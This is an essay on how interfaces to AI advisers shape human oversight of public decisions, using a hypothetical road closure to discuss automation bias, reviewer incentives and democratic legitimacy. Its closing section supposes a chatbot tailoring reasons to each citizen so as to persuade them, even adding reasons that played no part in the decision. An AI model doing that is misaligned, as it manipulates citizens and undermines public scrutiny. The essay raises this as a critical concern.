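# User interfaces for powerful AI systems in political and institutional decisions

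## What an interface to an AI adviser includes, and who uses it

An AI adviser is an AI system whose output informs a decision that a person or public body formally makes. Public authorities use such systems to sort replies to consultations, summarise asylum interviews and answer questions about local rules. A minister, caseworker, judge or council still makes the decision, but usually sees only part of the system's work, such as a paragraph, a number, a ranked list or a map. The interface is everything a person can use to receive, question, correct or reject the output.

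Several fields study such interfaces. Human-factors researchers, who look at how people work with machines, began with pilots and plant operators. Computer scientists later asked how a program can explain its output, and scholars of public administration ask what an official or a citizen can inspect. In *Interpretable to Whom?*, Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018) argued that nobody can call a system understandable without naming who is meant to understand it.

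### One road closure and four users

In a hypothetical case, a city is considering whether to close Mill Street, a shortcut past a primary school, to through traffic. The transport department gives an AI adviser two years of traffic counts, the crash records and 4,000 comments from the public. The adviser runs on a large language model, a system that composes text in response to instructions.

The citizen comments through a web form that has a chat window for help with the wording. After sending her comment, she sees a chart that groups it with 900 others under the label "worried about displaced traffic". She cannot tell whether the label fits what the others wrote, or what the official will read.

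The official sees more than anyone else. His screen shows a three-page summary, a table of themes with counts, a map of predicted traffic on the neighbouring streets, and a recommendation to close the road for a six-month trial, marked "high confidence". He has one afternoon to review this, and he can ask follow-up questions and open individual comments.

The council gets a page that the official wrote from the summary. The page still has the map but not the confidence label. The councillors vote for the trial without being able to see which sentences began as AI output.

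The resident who appeals depends on a carer who drives to her along Mill Street every morning. She receives a notice with two sentences of reasons. She is an affected person, meaning someone the decision is about, and like many affected people she never sees the AI output. She lacks contestability, which is the ability to see, challenge and correct what a decision is based on.

Tomsett and colleagues distinguish six roles around a machine-learning system, and most of these people fit one. The official is an operator, who puts questions to the system and receives its answers directly. The councillors are executors, who make decisions from what operators pass to them, which may be only a summary. The resident is a decision-subject. The firm that built the adviser is its creator, and a lawyer who reviews the decision on appeal is an examiner. The sixth role, the data-subject, covers people whose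 personal data trained the system. The commenting citizen fits this role poorly, because the city uses her words as evidence for a single decision. In *Addressing the Synergy Gap*, Turchi, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ask designers to remember people who are affected by a decision but have little say in how it is made, and she is closer to that group.

The roles matter because the people in them want different things. In an example from Tomsett and colleagues, a loan applicant wants to know what would lower her risk score, while the lender fears that applicants who know too much will game it. Similarly, if the city in the Mill Street case published exactly how the adviser groups comments, a well-organised campaign could write its letters to enlarge the largest group. Tomsett and colleagues also expect that a system's inner workings will rarely matter to an executor who does not operate it.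 This fits a council less well, because councillors who know nothing about how the summary was produced cannot judge what it leaves out, and they are the ones who answer to voters.

Institutions also differ in when a person checks the AI's output. Usually a human in the loop reviews or approves it before it takes effect. *Explain Your Code* (2026) describes a course in which the check came afterwards. An AI system examined 247 students in 546 sittings, and no member of staff reviewed a grade before it went on record. Students could appeal to teaching assistants, who then read the transcript and the code. Students filed 23 appeals across 461 graded results, and 13 of the appeals came from one recurring error, which the course corrected for every affected student. Appeals can therefore expose a systematic fault, but they catch only the errors that somebody notices and thinks worth contesting.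 Errors are harder to notice for the Mill Street resident, who does not know what the adviser made of her neighbours' comments, than for a student who knows what she said in the examination.

### The parts of an interface

*Towards a Science of Human-AI Decision Making*, a 2021 survey of experiments, divides AI assistance into the prediction, information about the prediction such as its uncertainty, information about the model, and the arrangements for using it, such as the workflow. For public decisions, it helps to use a slightly different division into five parts, because a designer can change any one of them without changing the others.

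The first is the content the adviser selects. The adviser has summarized 4,000 comments as eleven themes, and a concern that fits none of them won't appear on any later page, however well the page is laid out.

An interface also sets the form in which material reaches the official, which can be a single answer, a ranking of options, a summary, a score or a map. *Human/AI Collective Intelligence for Deliberative Democracy* (De Liddo, Anastasiou and Buckingham Shum, 2026) compares platforms for public debate that differ in this way. Kialo arranges a debate as a tree of arguments for and against, while Pol.is asks people to vote on short statements and displays the groups that emerge. The tree makes it easy to see which objection answers which claim but hard to see how many people hold either, and the opinion groups do roughly the reverse. In the paper's workshops with 35 people from civic organisations,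 participants wanted clear explanations of how a deliberation had reached its results. They work on citizen participation professionally, so the finding may not apply to casual commenters.

Users misread stated confidence more easily than any other part of the interface. "High confidence" on the Mill Street recommendation could refer to the traffic forecast, the count of comments, or the judgement that a quieter school street is worth longer journeys elsewhere. The forecast and the count have right answers, so we can measure their calibration, which is the match between confidence and how often the answer is right. If the system is well calibrated, about eighty of every hundred forecasts it gives at 80% confidence will come true. We can't measure calibration for the judgement about the school street because it has no right answer.

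Sources make an output traceable, meaning that users can follow a statement back to what it is based on. For example, a link from "many residents fear displaced traffic" to the comments it summarizes reduces the time and effort users need to check whether the statement is correct.

Finally, the interface includes ways for the user to question and correct the adviser. The official may be able to move a comment to another theme, ask for the strongest case against closure, or reject the recommendation and record his reasons. Turchi and colleagues count control and initiative among the main design choices: a system can wait for questions or raise concerns unasked, and it can recommend, criticise a user's own proposal, or lay out information. The interface also determines when the user sees the recommendation. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) contrasts an AI-first workflow, where the recommendation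 comes before the person has formed a view, with a human-first workflow, where the person makes a provisional decision before seeing the AI's answer. In the studies it reviews, people using the AI-first workflow decide faster and feel more confident, but follow wrong recommendations more often.

A language model's wording appears in all five parts of the interface. In older software, a designer wrote each label and warning in advance. A language model composes new sentences for each user, so of two officials who ask the same question, one may read "the evidence supports closure" and the other "closure could be worth trying". Such differences affected users well before language models. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's review of research on trust, reports that computers that used phrases like "You should definitely do this" appealed more to dominant people, while those that used "Perhaps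 you should do this" appealed more to submissive people. This evidence concerns whether people liked the advice, and the phrasing did not indicate whether the advice was right.

When an official asks a language model for its reasons, the fluent reply may not reflect the actual basis of the output, as *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper's example of a general-purpose system in government is MyCity, a chatbot that New York City launched to guide business owners through local rules. It wrongly told employers that they could take a cut of their workers' tips. In a chatbot's reply, a false statement of law can look the same as a correct one. Whoever trains the model or writes its standing instructions therefore designs part of the interface, including whether the model recommends or only lists considerations,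 how it words doubt, and whether it mentions an objection that only a dozen people raised.

### Reliance, automation bias and anchoring

The terms for how users treat advice come largely from aviation and process control. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) describes plant operators and pilots who monitor automatic controls. Engineers install the controls because they do the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that the controls are working. When a computer decides faster than a person and weighs more factors, the person can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable, which Bainbridge called "an impossible task". Operators also lose skill without practice, so they may be unprepared to step in during an emergency. Parasuraman and Riley (1997) named two opposite failures: misuse, which is relying on automation too much, and disuse, which is neglecting it,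 often after repeated false alarms.

Reliance means acting on AI advice. Over-reliance is following wrong advice, and under-reliance is rejecting right advice. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without checking it independently. Anchoring is the influence of a first answer on a later judgement. For example, an official who reads "close the road" before opening any comments will tend to read them in light of that recommendation. Lee and See distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is behaviour. They also use "calibration" in a second sense, to mean the match between a person's trust and what the system can do.

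Trust and reliance need separate names because people can rely on a system they don't fully trust, as an experiment from the 1990s shows. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka had 80 students fly a simulated aircraft through 100 events, such as a gauge entering its red zone. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and gave directions. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of these, compared with 0.18 for students without it. On six other events the aid gave a wrong direction, and students followed it an average of 3.92 times, though they could have discovered the error by looking at another part of the same screen. They knew that the gauges were always accurate and the aid was not, and they estimated the aid's reliability at about 82% when it was 94%.

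The aided students still did better overall, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because the aid was usually right. A joystick task also took up most of their attention, so the result applies better to an official with one free afternoon than to a court with months. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a review of such studies, found automation bias in experts as well as novices and in teams as well as individuals, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. In a simulator study of airline-type pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues found that telling pilots they would have to account for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who felt accountable anyway checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, though they may simply be more careful people. Some pilots later "remembered" seeing confirming signals that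 had never appeared.

Under-reliance on AI is as real as over-reliance. *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (Simkute, 2024) reviews research on physicians, social workers and other professionals, and describes experts who either rely too heavily on AI systems they cannot inspect or refuse to use them.

### Why more capable AI is harder to check

Bainbridge's operator could not keep up with the computer, but an engineer with enough time could still go through its rules. Rystrøm and colleagues describe how this becomes harder from one type of system to the next. A hand-coded benefits calculator follows rules that people wrote and can read. The screening tool of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which scores the risk of child abuse or neglect from 1 to 20, learned its rules from past records, but an auditor can still look up how much each factor counts. Even experts cannot do this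 with a deep neural network, so auditors must test how it behaves instead. A general-purpose language model is harder still to audit, because an outside company trained it on data that the city cannot examine.

People could still check systems of these kinds by redoing the work and comparing the results. That check fails when the system can do what its users cannot. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) lists AI-assisted progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a long-open question about the equations that describe how fluids flow, among the advances of 2026. That progress is formally verified, which means that a computer program has checked every step of the proof, so mathematicians who could never have found the proof can rely on it. No program can check the Mill Street recommendation in that way. The trial will test the traffic forecast, but only after the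 vote, and no test will settle how to weigh a quiet school street against a longer bus ride.

Models that do well on hard problems can also fail easy ones. Kelly and colleagues gave 18 models 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repetition and every close variant of a question, their average fell to 86%. Given four tries, the same five solved every family of variants, so they were able to answer the questions but did so inconsistently. These rates do not carry over to everyday work, because the researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. The inconsistency is still a problem for an official who tests an adviser with a handful of questions before trusting it,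 since a correct reading of one street plan is weak evidence that the adviser will read the next one correctly. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, which is relevant to road schemes because they use many maps.

The official could redo the reading, but not the forecast. At a minute each, 4,000 comments would take him about 67 hours. Suppose he reads 50 at random instead, and 12 of the 4,000 mention carers who come by car, a point the summary omits. He has about a 14% chance of reading at least one of those 12. Links from the summary to its sources would not help him much, because a point the summary omits has no link.

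## Theory: when following an AI adviser improves a decision

A person who reviews an AI adviser's output can correct its errors but can also replace right answers with wrong ones. The review raises accuracy only if the corrections outnumber the new mistakes, which becomes harder as the adviser improves. A short formula gives the change in accuracy for questions with right answers, such as whether a comment supports or opposes the Mill Street closure.

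### The arithmetic of advised decisions

Suppose the adviser labels each comment as for or against, and the official accepts or changes each label. Let p be the adviser's accuracy, the share of its labels that are right. Let r1 be the chance that the final decision is right when the advice is right, and r0 the chance that it is right when the advice is wrong. Then

team accuracy = p·r1 + (1 − p)·r0.

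If the official accepted every label, r1 would be 1, r0 would be 0, and team accuracy would equal p. To do at least as well as the adviser alone, he needs p·r1 + (1 − p)·r0 ≥ p. Subtracting p·r1 from both sides gives

p·(1 − r1) ≤ (1 − p)·r0.

The left side is the share of all decisions in which he replaces correct advice with a wrong answer, and the right side is the share in which he corrects wrong advice. If the two are equal, his review changes which comments carry wrong labels but not how many. When a question has only two possible answers, the condition means that at least half of his changes must be correct.

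Suppose he repairs 30% of the wrong labels, so r0 = 0.3. If the adviser is 90% accurate, 100 of every 1,000 labels are wrong, and he repairs 30 of them. He does more harm than good if he spoils more than 30 of the 900 right labels, or 3.3%. If the adviser is 99% accurate, he repairs 3 of the 10 wrong labels, and the limit falls to 3 of the 990 right ones, or about 0.3%.

| Adviser's accuracy | Wrong labels per 1,000 | Repaired when r0 = 0.3 | Largest share of right labels he can spoil without lowering accuracy |
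|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 300 | 90 | 12.9% |
| 90% | 100 | 30 | 3.3% |
| 99% | 10 | 3 | 0.3% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.03% |

The possible benefit also shrinks as the adviser improves. An official who never changed a right label to a wrong one would raise accuracy from 90% to 93%, but from 99% only to 99.3%. Even these gains are probably overstated, because the table holds r0 constant. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) notes that human inspectors are more likely to miss a target when it is rare, so r0 probably falls as the adviser improves.

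*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) shows how the rate at which a person accepts advice limits their accuracy in decisions with two possible answers. Someone who accepts less than 80% of the advice from a 90% accurate adviser always does worse than the adviser, because they override more than 20 answers per hundred and at most 10 of those can be wrong. For a 99% accurate adviser, the threshold is 98%. People who cannot tell right advice from wrong, and so accept both at the same rate, cannot expect to beat the adviser. If they accept 70% of the advice from a 70% accurate adviser, they will be right about 58% of the time.

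Final accuracy alone does not show what went wrong. With a 70% accurate adviser, a person who recognises good advice but accepts too little of it can reach 60% accuracy by accepting only 30% of the advice, all of it right. Someone who cannot recognise errors can also reach 60%, by accepting 90% of the advice and changing only right answers. A warning to be more sceptical would make both people less accurate. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) therefore recommends measuring responses to right and wrong advice separately.

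### Oversight of very accurate systems

Reviewers' decisions can be much less accurate than the AI advice they receive. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025), people judged whether statements were truthful, with advice from a model that was 90% accurate. They were right 76% of the time, so their wrong changes to the model's answers outnumbered their right ones by about 14 in every 100 judgements.

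AI advice can improve a person's decisions even when the AI alone would do better. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, asked people to judge whether factual statements were true, with estimates from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. People working alone were right 68.9% of the time and people who saw the estimates 72.3%, while the AI alone reached 73.3%. Showing the advice therefore improves accuracy when a person must make such decisions, but when they can be automated, adding the person lowers accuracy by one percentage point. The participants' main fault was overconfidence in their own judgement, more than distrust of the AI.

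In the August 2026 version of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues also predict results for GPT-5.6 Sol, a much stronger model, assuming that people would respond to its estimates in the same way. The AI alone scores 86.4%, and people who decide every statement with its advice would score 83.0%. The best arrangement would score 86.7% by having the AI decide the statements it is confident about and people decide the 13.9% to which it gives a probability of truth between about 33% and 69%.

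The formula explains why human review is more likely to help when the AI is unsure. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), the AI was right on only 46 of the 122 questions on which it was unsure. A reviewer who corrected 30% of the 76 wrong answers could get almost half of the 46 right ones wrong and still match the AI's accuracy. But when the AI was wrong on these questions, people who saw its output adopted its answer more than half the time.

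One response is to withhold the advice in some cases. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) re-examined an earlier experiment in which people estimated whether defendants would break their release terms. In 36% of predictions, the person's first estimate was more accurate than the algorithm's, and in 32% of those cases the person did worse after seeing the algorithm's estimate. Noti and Chen trained a second model to show the advice only when it was likely to improve on the person's first estimate. In their own experiment, people predicted more accurately with this model than when they always saw the advice.

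If people see only the cases the AI is uncertain about, however, nobody reviews the errors it makes confidently, so the safety of this arrangement depends on how well calibrated the AI is.

An authority will also find it hard to learn whether its reviewers are useful. In 1,000 decisions, a 99% accurate adviser makes about 10 errors. If reviewers catch three of them, the 95% confidence interval for r0 runs from about 7% to 65%, so the reviewers could be almost useless or could be catching most errors.

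### When a user checks an output

So far r0 has been a fixed number, but it depends on whether the person checks at all. In a simple model, a user checks an output when

cost of checking < (chance of error) × (loss from an error) × (chance that checking finds it).

Suppose the Mill Street summary states how many lorries use the road each day. The official needs 10 minutes to compare this number with the traffic counts, and would notice an error 80% of the time. An error he missed would take ten hours, or 600 minutes, to put right later. If one such statement in ten is wrong, checking saves 0.10 × 600 × 0.8 = 48 minutes on average, so he checks. If one in a hundred is wrong, checking saves 4.8 minutes, less than the 10 it takes, so under the rule he does not check, even if he has no automation bias.

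Much of the benefit of a more reliable adviser can disappear in this way. When the adviser's error rate is 10%, he checks every statement and misses a fifth of the errors, so 2% of the statements he passes to the council are wrong. When the error rate falls to 2%, checking saves 9.6 minutes, which is just too little to justify it, so he passes everything on without checking and 2% of the statements are still wrong.

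Suppose the interface links each number to the relevant row of the traffic data, so that the check takes 2 minutes. He will then check even at a 1% error rate, and only 0.2% of the statements he passes on will be wrong. Without the link, a warning that made him attentive enough to notice every error would raise the average saving from a check at that error rate from 4.8 to 6 minutes, which is still less than the 10 minutes the check takes. A warning can work if he has underestimated the error rate or the loss, but otherwise checking would take more time than he expects to save.

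In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), the user chooses how long to check a draft, and each further minute is less likely to reveal an error. In one example, an error takes 5 minutes to find on average and 10 minutes to repair if caught, or 600 if it gets through. Checking is then worthwhile only when more than about 0.85% of drafts contain an error. Above that rate, a user who knows how often the adviser errs lets errors through in about 0.85% of drafts. A more accurate adviser therefore saves time but doesn't reduce the share of drafts that go out with an error, until it errs so rarely that checking is no longer worthwhile. If errors took half as long to find, only about 0.42% of drafts would go out with an error.

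Misjudging an adviser's reliability wastes time, and overestimating it can waste more time than underestimating it. In the same example, a user who believes that a fairly unreliable adviser's error rate is a tenth of its true value saves about 12 minutes per draft, but loses 33.5 minutes overall once someone has dealt with the extra errors. A user who believes that the error rate is ten times its true value loses 7 minutes. Lijo tested part of the model on AI reviewers, which checked less and missed more errors when their instructions understated the error rate, but this is weak evidence about people.

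Checking is harder to justify under a heavy workload, because each minute spent on one output delays the rest. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026) describes a reviewer who checks only drafts whose risk of error exceeds a threshold. The threshold equals the cost of attention divided by the product of the review's effectiveness and the loss from an error. In one illustration, risky drafts become more common, the queue grows, and the threshold rises from about 11% to 33%. The reviewer then lets through unchecked a draft with a 30% chance of error, just when such drafts have become more common. A public authority could face the same situation shortly before a consultation deadline.

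The person who checks may also bear little of the loss from an error. If a false lorry count would take up just one hour of the official's own time, checking saves him only 4.8 minutes on average, even at a 10% error rate, so he skips it. He does not take into account the resident who depends on her carer's visits. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this difference between a worker's interests and an institution's. Each worker in the model does the task alone, accepts the AI's output unchecked, or accepts it after checking. A small change in ability can switch a worker from one of these choices to another. Better AI can lead workers who are poor at finding errors to hand over tasks that they did better themselves.

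To show how data could fit the model, Huang and colleagues use 38 patient cases diagnosed by one clinician. The clinician matched the experts on 17 cases when working alone and on 15 with the AI's advice, which cut the time per case by about a third. The AI alone matched them on 14. The sample is too small to show that the advice did harm, but the results fit the pattern in the model, where the clinician works faster with advice and does slightly better than the AI, but no better than when working alone.

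### Paying for vigilance and making checks cheaper

Better AI gives people less reason to make an effort, as Dell'Acqua modelled earlier in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if an institution pays reviewers only for accuracy, the payment needed to keep them checking rises without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. This happens because a reviewer's care changes the result only when the AI has made an error. If the error rate falls from 10% to 1%, care makes a difference a tenth as often, so a simple bonus for each right answer must be about ten times as large to have the same effect. More elaborate bonus schemes slow this growth but do not cap the payment.

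The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* describes related work by Bastani and Cachon, in which an organisation may sensibly prefer a less reliable system because it keeps reviewers engaged. Oversight costs less when the system fails in predictable places, because reviewers know where to look.

Yin and colleagues propose planting errors. The institution replaces the AI's output with a wrong one in a small share of cases and pays a bonus to reviewers who catch it. If 5% of files contain a planted error, a reviewer who checks 100 files has about five chances to earn the bonus, however accurate the AI is. Planted errors also make r0 easier to measure. If reviewers catch 30 of 100 planted errors, the confidence interval narrows to about 21% to 40%. The method works only if the correct answers are known and reviewers cannot tell planted errors from real ones.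 A public authority would also have to remove every planted error before anyone acted on the file.

Making checks quicker and easier avoids these complications. In the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn't Automatically Make AI Better*, Cachon says anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve outcomes. The benefit grows with the number of readers. *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) observes that the author of a scientific paper structures an argument once, while every reader has to verify it. If the Mill Street official spends an hour adding links to his page, and 30 councillors each save ten minutes, the council saves a net four hours.

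Cachon's claim holds only for errors that the inspection can find. If it has no chance of finding an error, it is worthless however little effort it takes. For example, the links in a summary cannot lead a reader to a concern that the summary omits. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) illustrates this limit with a simulation of US food-benefit payments. When AI flagged every error of the kinds it could detect and people reviewed only the flagged cases, 21 jurisdictions reached the simulation's target. When AI flagged only 60% of those errors but people also reviewed unflagged cases in the ordinary way, 25 did. An authority that replaces ordinary review with quick checks of AI output may therefore lose more than it gains.

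### Shared errors and unequal losses

The team-accuracy formula holds whether or not people and AI err on the same cases, because r0 already describes how well people do when the AI is wrong. It is a mistake, though, to guess r0 from how well they work alone. An official who labels 80% of comments correctly without help will correct far fewer than 80% of the adviser's wrong labels if the adviser fails on ironic comments and irony misleads him too. Agarwal and colleagues found a small overlap of this kind, since the statements on which the AI was confident were also slightly easier for people.

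The formula also doesn't account for whether an adviser's errors resemble one another. Suppose 2,000 comments support the closure, 2,000 oppose it, and the adviser labels 98% correctly. If its 80 errors fall at random, they mostly cancel out, and the reported difference between the sides is typically about 18 comments. If all 80 are opposing comments that it labels as support, its accuracy is still 98%, but it reports a majority of 160 for the closure, though the sides are tied.

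Errors can spread across institutions in the same way. Suppose 100 cities use different advisers, each of which independently gets 1% of legal questions wrong. On a typical question, about one city gets a wrong answer, and its lawyers can notice that other cities do things differently. If all the cities use the same adviser, they are all wrong on the same 1% of questions. The average error rate does not change, but no city has a different answer that could reveal the mistake, and courts may have to reopen decisions in every city.

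Testing is a weak defence against rare shared errors. Lijo calculates that an institution needs 352 consecutive error-free drafts to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is below 0.85%. This calculation assumes that each draft is independent evidence about the same kind of task. If all 352 drafts concern ordinary streets, they provide little evidence about the risk of error in the first draft about a street that leads to a hospital.

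Errors also differ in how much harm they do, but the condition for improving on the AI weights them equally. If a missed error does ten times as much harm as a wrongly rejected answer, a reviewer can reject ten times as much right advice and still improve on the AI. For a 99% accurate adviser and r0 = 0.3, the limit rises from 0.3% to 3% of right advice. A reviewer can therefore lower accuracy and still reduce total harm. In an asylum case, for example, wrongly rejecting the AI's advice might lead to an unnecessary second interview, while missing an error might send someone back to danger. Someone must decide how many unnecessary interviews are justified to prevent one such error, which cannot be determined from accuracy data.

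The number of decisions matters too. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, AI triples the number of applications that reach an agency, while better screening halves the agency's error rate. Harmful approvals rise by half even though each decision is more reliable.

### Choices without a right answer

p, r1 and r0 have no values unless each case has a right answer. Even factual questions can lack a reliable answer key. When Agarwal and colleagues audited 20 of GPT-5.6 Sol's apparent errors, they traced 12 to a wrong or ambiguous key. If 1% of a key is wrong, a perfect adviser scores only 99%, and a reviewer who changes its correct answers to match the key seems to improve on it. In other cases, nobody can observe the right answer. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, point out that we never see how a defendant who had to post bail would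 have behaved if released without it.

The vote on Mill Street can't be checked against a correct answer. Two councillors can accept the same traffic forecast and count of comments and still vote differently, because one cares more about a safe school street and the other about carers' journeys. If one of them rejects the adviser's recommendation, nobody can say whether she has corrected a mistake or rejected good advice. Calling her vote under-reliance assumes that the adviser weighed the two concerns correctly.

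A developer can still produce an accuracy score by choosing a substitute for the right answer, such as travel time saved, agreement with experts, or agreement with past council votes. But choosing a substitute settles part of the political question before the council meets. An adviser that predicted past votes with 99% accuracy would apply earlier councils' priorities to new decisions. If a councillor elected to change those priorities departed from them, the formula would treat those departures as errors.

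One could reply that political choices can be mistaken by the chooser's own standards. If a councillor would have voted differently had she known about the 12 comments on carers, she can reasonably say that the summary misled her. A useful test of advice is therefore whether she would still have voted the same way with the information the adviser left out. But the same omission can mislead one councillor and make no difference to another, so there is no single p for the whole council.

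Accuracy remains a sensible goal for the parts of a political decision that have right answers, such as the traffic forecast, the count of comments and what the law allows. Councillors on both sides are worse off if these are wrong. They can hold the adviser to that standard only if the interface separates these statements from the recommendation, instead of putting a single "high confidence" label on both.

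## Theory and law: why a public decision must be understandable, and to whom

Suppose the Mill Street adviser made no factual mistakes, and the council followed its recommendation to close the road. The resident whose carer drives along it could still object if nobody could tell her why the council closed it. Political philosophers connect this objection to legitimacy, a public body's right to exercise power over people. In the public reason tradition, which John Rawls developed, a state may use its power only for reasons that citizens can reasonably accept. People cannot accept or reject reasons they never see, so an authority owes them its reasons even when its decision is accurate.

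### Why accuracy is not enough

Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, applied this argument to algorithms. He uses "algocracy" for a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them, even if officials still sign every decision. Danaher argues that a legitimate procedure must let people take part in it and understand it, and that growing reliance on algorithms makes both harder, which threatens legitimacy even when results improve. The problem is separate from privacy, because a city could obtain everyone's consent to use their data and still make decisions for reasons nobody can understand.

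Danaher adapts the philosopher David Estlund's argument about rule by experts. If good results alone made a government legitimate, citizens ought to hand power to whoever judges best. People who reject that conclusion must also value something about the procedure, and they have the same reason to object when the better judge is a program. Danaher thinks a rough description of the program is not enough, because a citizen who knows only that a tax program picks out likely evaders cannot dispute the factors it uses. But he does not want to abolish such programs. They can find evasion that an understaffed agency would miss, and they may be less biased than officials. He weighs these benefits against the loss of understanding.

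Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that citizens must be able to find out whether those in power follow proper procedures and have the authority to act. In one of Lazar's examples, a town uses a computer to choose 100 litter constables in secret and keeps no record. A constable then tells a passer-by to pick up some litter. Even if the appointment was genuine, the passer-by cannot confirm it, and Lazar doubts that the order gives anyone a reason to obey.

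Lazar thinks an authority owes explanations to the person a decision affects, but mainly to the political community, because the community authorises its power. When asked, the authority must be able to give an explanation that a reasonably competent citizen could use to check how it acted. The explanation must state which rules the authority applied, what evidence it used, whether it treated similar cases alike, whether a small change in the data would have reversed the result, and who was responsible. None of this requires an account of a model's internal calculations. Australia's "Robodebt" system, for example, sent out thousands of debt notices calculated from people's average income, which the law did not allow. Citizens needed to know the averaging rule to see what was wrong, but they did not need to know how the software carried it out.

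For Mill Street, the city could publish its instructions to the adviser, the comments and traffic counts it supplied, and the name of the official. It could also run the adviser ten times, reordering the comments each time. If only six runs recommended closure, citizens would learn more from that result than from a "high confidence" label.

Lazar also counts contestability as part of legitimate procedure, meaning that people must be able to challenge decisions and, through their representatives, replace those who make them. An explanation does little for a resident who cannot challenge it, and a resident who appeals without one has to guess what to dispute.

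Lazar argues that an authority must do more than justify its decision, because people can learn from a justification whether the decision was acceptable, but not how the authority reached it. By this argument, the council should explain what part the adviser played in closing the road, as well as why closing it was justified. Language models strengthen the argument because they can write a plausible case for closing the road and another for keeping it open within a minute, so a persuasive statement of reasons is weak evidence that anybody acted on them.

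*The root of algocratic illegitimacy* (2025) argues that opacity undermines legitimacy only when it leads to violations of people's rights or of duties towards them, and that algorithms do not seem to have such duties. The point about algorithms matters less for an AI adviser, because the council still makes the decision and has duties to residents. But the paper's focus on rights helps to rank cases. An unexplained traffic forecast for a side street may violate nobody's rights, while an unexplained refusal of asylum can prevent the applicant from defending herself.

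*Public Constitutional AI* (2024) distinguishes an authority's right to rule from people's belief that it has this right, and argues that opaque systems probably damage both. Only experiments and surveys can establish how opacity affects people's belief, and whether giving reasons helps to secure losers' consent, which means that people who wanted another outcome accept the decision.

### Trusting experts without following them

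Officials already rely on experts whose work they cannot follow. Councillors approve a bridge without checking the engineer's calculations, and few people think this makes the decision illegitimate. Danaher replies that reliance on experts is a compromise we should overcome if we can, and that algorithms may widen the gap between experts and citizens. This is not very convincing, because no council could work if its members had to follow every calculation. Whether councillors may rely on an AI adviser in the same way depends on what makes their reliance on the engineer reasonable.

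Lazar discusses a medical treatment that works for unknown reasons. Patients can sensibly accept it because trials have measured its effects and doctors' interests largely match their own. The city can have similar grounds to accept the adviser's traffic forecast, since it can compare earlier forecasts with later traffic counts. It has no such grounds to accept the recommendation, because there is no right answer to compare it with. A track record also applies only to the version of the system that was tested. If the supplier replaces the model in March, the city's test results from January describe a system it no longer uses.

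Councillors who cannot judge one expert's advice can compare it with another's. If opponents of the closure commission their own forecast, and it predicts twice as much traffic on a neighbouring street, councillors may not know which forecast is right, but they will know to ask about that street. Danaher doubted that personal AI assistants could help citizens understand official algorithms in this way, because governments and companies would still hold the data, and citizens would depend on whoever built the assistants and might simply defer to them. Capable models are now widely available, but they cannot examine traffic data that the city has not released. A resident's assistant may also repeat the adviser's mistakes if both run on the same model.

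Appeals can correct a decision even if nobody understands the system behind it, as they did for the students whom an AI system examined. But unless an authority tells people that it used AI and which statements it relied on, a low number of appeals is poor evidence that there were few errors.

Always being right about the facts would not give an expert the right to govern. Peter's *Political Authority and Expertise* discusses the view that a body can issue binding orders only if it has the standing to hold people accountable, which superior knowledge alone does not provide. Councillors can therefore adopt a forecast they could not have produced, but they must still explain to residents why they themselves value a quiet school street above a shorter journey for carers.

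Some defenders of AI add that human minds are opaque too, and officials may invent their reasons after deciding. Lazar answers that a public explanation shows which procedure officials followed, what evidence they had and what rationale they presented, and does not depend on their private motives. A public body can record the same things when it uses AI, so critics who ask for these records are not holding AI to a higher standard than human officials.

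### When every reader gets a different explanation

Public bodies have usually explained their decisions in documents everyone can read. A chatbot can write a new explanation for each person who asks, which is useful because it can translate the reasons for the closure, put them in simpler language, or answer the resident's question about her carer before telling her anything about the school. Lazar accepts that an explanation works only if it suits its audience, but does not think public bodies must adapt explanations to each individual.

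If they do, citizens may end up with no common account of the decision. Suppose the council had five reasons for the closure and the chatbot mentions two of them in each reply. It can give ten different accounts, all accurate. If it picks the reasons at random, two neighbours have a 30% chance of hearing no reason in common. If it picks the reasons that matter most to each person, that chance is higher for neighbours with different concerns. A parent may hear about the school, while a shopkeeper hears that the trial will last only six months. Each may accept the closure for reasons that the other has never heard and would dispute.

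Public scrutiny then becomes harder, because neighbours cannot notice inconsistent reasons unless they compare replies, and an appeal body has to establish which account to review. A model that picks the reasons each reader is most likely to accept is also persuading people, even if every sentence is true. Some replies may include reasons that played no part in the decision.

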